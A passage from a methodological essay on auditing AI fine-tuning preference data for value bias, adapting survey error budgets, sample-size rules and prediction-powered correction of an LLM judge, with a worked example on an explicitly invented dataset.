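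The effect of a data error also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles. A pass-through measured on one starting model may therefore not apply to another.

### Ranking the errors by strength of evidence

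Two studies suggest how much processing errors, such as those made in filtering, could change a model's values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues searched six existing preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, for pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a given value. They found 4,000 pairs for each of the 49 values, and training on them shifted models toward the intended value. Datasets with a small average value gap can therefore contain many pairs with a wide gap, and a filter that happened to concentrate those pairs could change a model's values. But removing suspicious examples may change very little. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, replacing answers removed traits that deletion did not.

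| Error | Best evidence that it changes trained values | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Models' positions follow one-sided answers and labels | Measured at eleven doses, and with reversed labels |
| Validity | A different reward for the same conversations removed the gains | Measured by comparing two rewards, but not on political positions |
| Processing | Selecting pairs by value changes that value | Measured for deliberate selection, inferred for ordinary filters |
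| Coverage | Leaving out health data did little harm on health tests, and opinions spread weakly to missing questions | Measured in part, without varying the dose |
| Nonresponse | Models trained on WildChat became neutral, and most of a sample of its neutral answers were refusals | Inferred, because no one varied the refusals |
| Sampling | A chance imbalance should act like any other imbalance | Inferred |

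Measurement error comes first because several teams changed the answers or labels directly and the trained models changed accordingly. This applies to errors that mostly point in the same direction. Random mistakes tend to weaken a preference, as they do in human labels. The table omits inherited traits because they can arise without any visible error in a label, although researchers have also measured the transfer of opinions through task data.

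The order reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. For example, sampling comes last because nobody has isolated its effect on values. With 120 seeds, the share of balanced choices has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a pipeline with a true share of 50% could produce a file with 53.6%. By the DPO formula, training fully on that file would turn even odds into an 81% preference. A second file from new seeds would show whether this matters in practice.

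For the invented file, the first training runs should test the judge's 7-point excess and the length filter's 4.5 points. Both change the share of chosen answers that are balanced, so the evidence from one-sided labels probably also applies to the filter. The missing topics are better left to later runs, when the test should include questions about land reform and religion in schools.

### Objections to the ranking

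Most measurements at known doses come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might separate a judge's quirks from real preferences more easily, or learn both more thoroughly. The Gemini, Claude and OpenAI results indicate that fine-tuning data probably influences larger models too, but they don't measure the pass-through for political positions. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size, so a developer should measure the pass-through on the model it intends to release.

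A stated position is also an imperfect measure of a value. A model might write in favour of immigration and still treat an immigrant unfairly when it screens job applications. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempts show that a score can improve on one test while behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Choosing between actions, as in the scenarios of Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, is closer to behaviour but still hypothetical. The value questions for the invented file should include some tasks where a position would affect what the assistant does, such as summarizing a debate about inheritance tax.

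Multiple-choice tests can confuse learning the answer format with learning opinions. Before training, the base models in the opinion-mixture experiments picked the first option for at least 94.9% of questions, so their answers gave no meaningful baseline, and SFT taught them the format and the opinions together. Bhatia and colleagues found that models also follow the leanings of their data in free text, which supports ranking measurement error first. The amplification figures are less likely to carry over, because they come only from multiple-choice questions and the amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned first, as many current assistants do.

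The hardest objection concerns developers who rely more on reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues changed a wide range of behaviour by changing 5% of the reinforcement learning data, which seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's finding that later stages added little to SFT. The two results are compatible if later training changes values only when its rewards favour some values over others. A reward for correct code or general helpfulness may do so only weakly, like a preference pair with a small value gap. OpenAI's comparison of two rewards fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation across both companies' models.

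Later training doesn't necessarily erase the effects of earlier training. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of training on documents about Anthropic's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. An auditor should therefore ask the model the value questions after each stage of training: SFT, preference training and any reinforcement learning. If the share of balanced answers jumps at one stage, the auditor should look for the error in that stage's data or rewards.

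## Combining the estimates into an error budget

The audit of the invented file produced separate estimates of the error from missing topics, refusals, the judge and the length filter. An error budget lists these in one table, with the size, direction and uncertainty of each, so the developer can see which repair would help most.

Economists have built such budgets for household surveys by linking people's answers to government records. *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination* (Meyer and Mittag, 2021) splits total survey error into generalized coverage error, item nonresponse (skipped questions) and measurement error. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to 18 measures of income and government benefits, using more than two decades of the survey behind official US poverty statistics. The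 bias was above 40% for nearly half of the measures. Most of the bias came from people who received a payment but did not report it, so more accurate reporting would help more than higher response rates.

A dataset auditor has no equivalent of benefit payment records, which exist whether or not a survey asks about the payments. No record shows which of two answers on inheritance tax a future user would prefer, so the auditor has to buy human labels for a small sample, and those labels contain mistakes. A health survey that had to piece together its evidence is therefore a closer model.

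### A published budget

The US government estimates childhood vaccination rates by phoning households and then asking the children's doctors for records. The 2024 survey found that 71.0% of children aged 19 to 35 months had received a full series of seven vaccines. In *Error Profile for the 2024 NIS-Child*, Seeskin, Skalland and colleagues (2026) estimated how far off such figures were.

They took each input from the best source available. For nonresponse, they used a separate national health survey. For measurement, they used projects that had matched children in the survey to state or local vaccination registries and found doses missing from the doctors' reports. They then randomly drew a plausible value for each input, calculated the total error, and repeated this 10,000 times.

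| Error | Average, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +0.1 | −0.1 to 0.4 |
| Nonresponse | −2.0 | −6.6 to 2.7 |
| Measurement | −8.2 | −11.1 to −5.2 |
| Sampling | +0.1 | −2.9 to 3.1 |
| Total, before weighting adjustments | −10.2 | −13.6 to −6.3 |
| Total, after weighting adjustments | −9.2 | −12.6 to −5.3 |

The usual margin of error for the 71.0% is 1.2 points either way, yet the true figure is probably about 80%. The nonresponse row could be zero or positive, and Seeskin and colleagues kept it with its wide interval. The measurement row is less certain than its interval suggests, because the registry matches date from 2017 and 2019 and covered only some states and cities. The budget therefore assumes that doctors' reports had not become much more or less complete by 2024.

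### The budget for the invented file

The same layout works for the contested pairs. Each row starts from the share that the previous step left.

| Step | Balanced answer wins | Effect, in points | Standard error of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 50% | | | |
| Coverage | 52% | +2 | 0.7 | Human labels on covered and missing topics |
| Nonresponse | 50.5% | −1.5 | 0.5 | Human labels on completed and refused prompts |
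| Judge | 57.5% | +7 | 1.8 | 800 pairs labelled by people and the judge |
| Length filter | 62% | +4.5 | 0 | The developer's own records |
| Total | 62% | +12 | 2.0 | |

The judge row combines validity error from the vague instruction with the judge's own measurement error. Sampling has no row because it adds nothing on average, but it makes the result less predictable. A new set of 120 seeds would typically move the share by 1.8 points. (The judge row has the same standard error by coincidence. That one describes how well the auditor knows the judge's excess.) The typical size of the whole error, for a developer who might run the pipeline again, is the root mean squared error:

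√(12² + 1.8²) ≈ 12.1 points

The next table shows what each repair would do to it, if the other rows stayed as they are.

| Repair | Remaining bias | Sampling error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12 | 1.8 | 12.1 |
| Double the seeds | +12 | 1.3 | 12.1 |
| Recover the refused prompts | +13.5 | 1.8 | 13.6 |
| Add the missing topics | +10 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| Remove the length filter | +7.5 | 1.8 | 7.7 |
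| Correct the judge | +5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Correct the judge and remove the filter | +0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Doubling the number of seeds barely reduces the typical error at first. Once the judge and filter errors are addressed, it becomes the best remaining option, cutting the typical error from 1.9 to about 1.4 points.

Recovering only the refusals increases the total error because their absence had been offsetting part of the other errors. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* gives a similar example, in which simulated respondents produce a figure of 52% when the truth is 50%. The simulation has too many people from one group, which lowers the figure by 8 points, and its answers are too high in both groups, which raises it by 10. Correcting only the group sizes moves the figure to 60%.

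The refusals should still be addressed, because the model needs examples of how to answer the refused prompts, and errors that cancel in an average can still harm training. Meyer and colleagues make the same point about surveys, where individual errors have tended to grow even when the net bias was stable. The auditor should therefore report gross error next to net error. The judge's net error is 7 points, but its labels differed from people's on 25% of pairs.

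The developer should start with the filter. Correcting the judge would help more, but the developer kept the pairs that the filter removed, so restoring them takes almost no work. If the file still needs a minimum length, the filter could drop a pair when either answer is too short, so that removal no longer depends on which answer won.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The split between rows depends on the order in which the auditor counts them. Suppose, ignoring refusals and the filter, that the judge's excess is 7 points on the covered topics but 12 on the missing ones. In build order, coverage adds 2 points and the judge adds 7, for a total of 9.

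Counting the judge's error first gives a different split. If the judge had labelled every topic, it would have chosen the balanced answer in 59% of pairs on the covered topics and 54% on the missing ones, or 58% overall, so the judge adds 8 points. Dropping the missing topics then raises the share from 58% to 59%, so coverage adds only 1 point. The total is still 9 points, and neither way of splitting it is more correct.

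*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* proves the general result and recommends reporting which starting point was used. Build order is the natural choice for a dataset because the auditor can follow the cases through the pipeline. It is a less reliable guide to repairs, because removing one error can change another. For example, the length filter acts on whichever answer the judge chose. If the judge's excess disappeared and the filter kept the same proportion of each kind of win, the filter would add 4.7 points instead of 4.5. That difference is trivial, but the auditor has to calculate it or rerun the step to find out.

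### How uncertain the total is

The total's standard error of 2.0 is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors in the rows. The bias is therefore probably between 8 and 16 points. For more complicated budgets, drawing the inputs at random thousands of times and recomputing the total each time gives an estimate of its standard error.

Analysts usually run both methods assuming that the rows have independent errors, as Seeskin and colleagues do for their inputs. That assumption fails if one panel supplies the labels for several rows. Suppose its members choose the balanced answer 2 points more often than the target population would. The shift cancels in the coverage and refusal rows, but it lowers the judge row from +7 to +5 and the total to +10, and nothing in the table would reveal the problem.

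An auditor could check the budget against an independent estimate of the target by drawing fresh prompts from a log of real requests, having response pairs written for them, and recruiting a new panel to label the pairs. With 600 independent labels, the standard error would be about 2 points. If the new panel chose the balanced answer 57% of the time instead of 50%, the gap would be 5 points rather than 12. Either one of the panels would then be unrepresentative or a row in the budget would be wrong.

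The auditor may have no labels for estimating some rows. Without labels for the refused prompts, the nonresponse row could be anywhere from −7.4 to +7.6 points, and the total could be from about 6 to 21 points with the other rows unchanged. The auditor should report that range, because entering zero for unmeasured errors would make the budget look better when less of the error had been measured.

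### How many records to check by hand

The budget follows one quantity, so it needs a companion check for ordinary faults such as truncated answers, refusals recorded as answers and factual mistakes. To estimate a fault rate p to within d either way with 95% confidence, a simple random sample needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

records. For a fault rate of about 5% and a margin of 1.5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.015², or 811. Halving the margin would take four times as many. The size of the file barely matters, since 811 records are about as informative about 60,000 pairs as about 6 million. If faults cluster by seed, the auditor should spread the sample over as many seeds as possible or multiply n by the design effect. A reviewer who finds no faults in 300 independent records can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

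A random sample of 811 pairs would contain only about 81 contested ones. If 20% of the contested pairs and 4% of the others were faulty, the margin of error for the contested pairs would be almost 9 points. Drawing 405 contested pairs and 406 others instead would reduce that margin to about 4 points and raise the margin for the whole file only from 1.6 to 1.8 points.

The auditor then has to weight the results, because each sampled contested pair represents about 15 pairs in the file and each of the other sampled pairs represents 133. The correct overall rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 4%, or 5.6%. Averaging the 811 sampled pairs without weights would give 12%.

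### Correcting a cheap judge with a small human sample

With a judge's labels on every pair and human labels on a few, an auditor can combine them through prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. In its simplest form,

corrected share = judge's share on the unlabelled pairs − judge's average excess over people on the labelled pairs

where "unlabelled" means without a human label. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance as

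p(1 − p)/n + (disagreement − difference²)/m

where p is the judge's share, n the number of pairs only the judge labelled, and m the number that people labelled too. In the invented file, before filtering, the judge chose the balanced answer in 57.3% of the 7,771 pairs outside the human sample. Subtracting its 7-point excess gives 50.3%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

The 800 human labels on their own also have a standard error of 1.8 points. The judge's thousands of extra labels add no precision because it disagrees with people so often. If it disagreed on 10% of pairs instead of 25%, with the same excess, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

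A refinement called power tuning gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they track the human labels. Here the best weight is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 51.2% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Without the judge's labels, the auditor would need about 1,040 human labels to get the same standard error, roughly 240 more than with them.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, on survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. Four ways of simulating respondents gave averages off by 35% to 86% of the true value. Correcting them with 100 human answers and power tuning reduced the error to between 3% and 5%. The corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers, with an average weight on the simulated ones of between 0.05 and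 0.30, depending on the question. The correction increased the effective sample size by an average of 7% at best, compared with using the human answers alone. Giving the simulated answers full weight made the estimates less precise than leaving them out.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its results. Bias was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. An auditor should likewise set aside some human labels when improving the judge, because labels used to train or tune it cannot also serve as an independent check.

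*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human-labelled items because PPI performs poorly with very few. In its simulations, tests on corrected scores kept false positives to the intended rate, while ordinary tests on uncorrected scores did not. Fifteen labels are far too few for the invented file, since the standard error of a share based on them is about 13 percentage points.

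Such a correction changes only the estimate, not the labels that the model trains on. It can also make the estimate for a particular group less accurate. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of the seven groups but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### What to publish

Official vaccination statistics set a useful example by giving the size and direction of an error in the report that people will cite. *Vaccination Coverage by Age 24 Months Among Children*, a government report based on the same survey, lists among its limitations that the survey underestimates coverage by up to 9 points for certain vaccines.

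No standard tells dataset developers what to disclose, so the following list is an inference from survey practice:

- The target statement, including whose judgement counts.
- The budget, with the order of the steps, the interval and sample size for each row, and the date of the evidence. Unmeasured errors should appear as "not measured".
- The table of outcome codes, from attempted prompts to final pairs.
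- The names and versions of the generator, judge and any filtering models, with their full instructions.
- The net and gross disagreement between the judge and people, by topic.
- The human-labelled pairs themselves, with each pair's chance of selection.

The last item is the most valuable to other researchers. Someone who cares about honesty instead of balance cannot use the 12-point figure, but could have people relabel the same pairs for honesty and weight the results correctly. Releasing the pairs the filter removed would also let others test a different filter. If the log contains private conversations, the developer may have to withhold some prompts and publish only the counts.

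### The LLM Data Auditor

Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead survey ways to evaluate model-generated data and organize them into a framework called the LLM Data Auditor. For text, it lists metrics under six headings: validity, fidelity, diversity, faithfulness, safety and benchmark contamination. The diversity metrics include the average similarity between texts and the proportion of word sequences that are unique.

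The shared vocabulary is misleading because "validity" in their framework means that text is well formed, while in a survey it means that a question measures the intended concept. An auditor might measure how well formed the text is by the share of sentences a grammar classifier accepts. The invented file could pass every grammar test even if its judge applied the wrong meaning of "harmless" to thousands of pairs. One of their fidelity metrics is closer to a coverage check because it compares synthetic text with real text. But it compares only the average vector of each collection, so differences in opposite directions can cancel.

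The larger difference is that these metrics have no common unit. An auditor can't add a similarity of 0.8 to a toxicity rate of 2%, or say which is worth spending more money to fix. The error budget allows such comparisons because every row measures the same quantity, but it covers only that quantity. A budget for balance would leave out toxic answers, invented facts and overlap with test questions, all of which the LLM Data Auditor includes. It makes sense to run the inexpensive automatic metrics on the whole file first and use strange results to choose which parts people should review.

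Zhang, Hu and colleagues also reviewed eight existing works on text to see which of their six dimensions each had evaluated. None measured validity with a dedicated metric, two measured faithfulness, and one each measured safety and contamination. Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca, got partial credit for validity, fidelity and diversity and none for the rest. Several of the eight are collections of web text or methods for checking answers, so the gaps are weak evidence of how often developers of fine-tuning data run such checks.

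### Whether one total is false precision

Adding a carefully measured row to a guess may produce a total that looks more certain than either. Reporting the bias as an interval of 8 to 16 points partly addresses this by showing how imprecise the estimate is, and even the low end justifies repairs. The ranking of the repairs is less certain than their value, because the judge row exceeds the filter row by 2.5 points, which is only 1.4 standard errors.

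The objection is right that the interval does not include doubt about the target. Seeskin and colleagues explicitly exclude from total survey error any mistakes in deciding what to measure. Suppose the developer decided that its own written policy should settle contested questions, and the policy favoured the balanced answer in 80% of pairs. The same file would then be 18 points too low instead of 12 too high, and correcting the judge's excess over ordinary users would increase the error. When reasonable people disagree about the target, the auditor should calculate a total for each candidate and state the target with it, because the total is meaningless otherwise.

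The total also describes the data and not the trained model, so the auditor still has to measure the pass-through.

### Whether the audit costs too much

The audit needs fewer human labels than the separate checks would need in total, because the 800 pairs used to test the judge can also supply the human figures for completed prompts and covered topics. Adding 400 labels on missing topics, 400 on refused prompts and the 811 records for the fault check brings the total to about 2,400 items. At a minute each, that is 40 hours, but contested answers take longer to read properly, so 200 hours may be more realistic. Rows that share labels have less independent errors, which the auditor should allow for in the interval.

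Much of the audit needs no human labels. The outcome codes and the filter row come from the developer's records, and swapping the order of answers takes only computing time. An auditor with little money should do these parts first, then label a few hundred contested pairs, and stop when the remaining uncertainty could no longer change what the developer does. For a large model, the training experiments are likely to be the expensive part.

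Later batches can take less work to audit. Seeskin and colleagues check whether errors have changed from year to year by comparing children born between January 2021 and May 2022, who belong in both the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Their vaccination rates by the age of 19 months should be the same in both. Three of 18 measures were significantly higher in 2024, perhaps because the survey had stopped collecting doctors' records two months early in 2023. A developer could similarly run the same few hundred prompts through the pipeline for every batch. If the results match, most of the old error budget probably still applies; otherwise, the auditor needs to measure again.

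For contested questions, the cost comparison may even favour replacing the judge with people. The invented file had 8,571 contested pairs before filtering. At three minutes each, people could label them all in about 430 hours, and the judge could label the 54,000 uncontested pairs. This would remove the largest row in the budget, though some labels would still be wrong because individual people make mistakes too.
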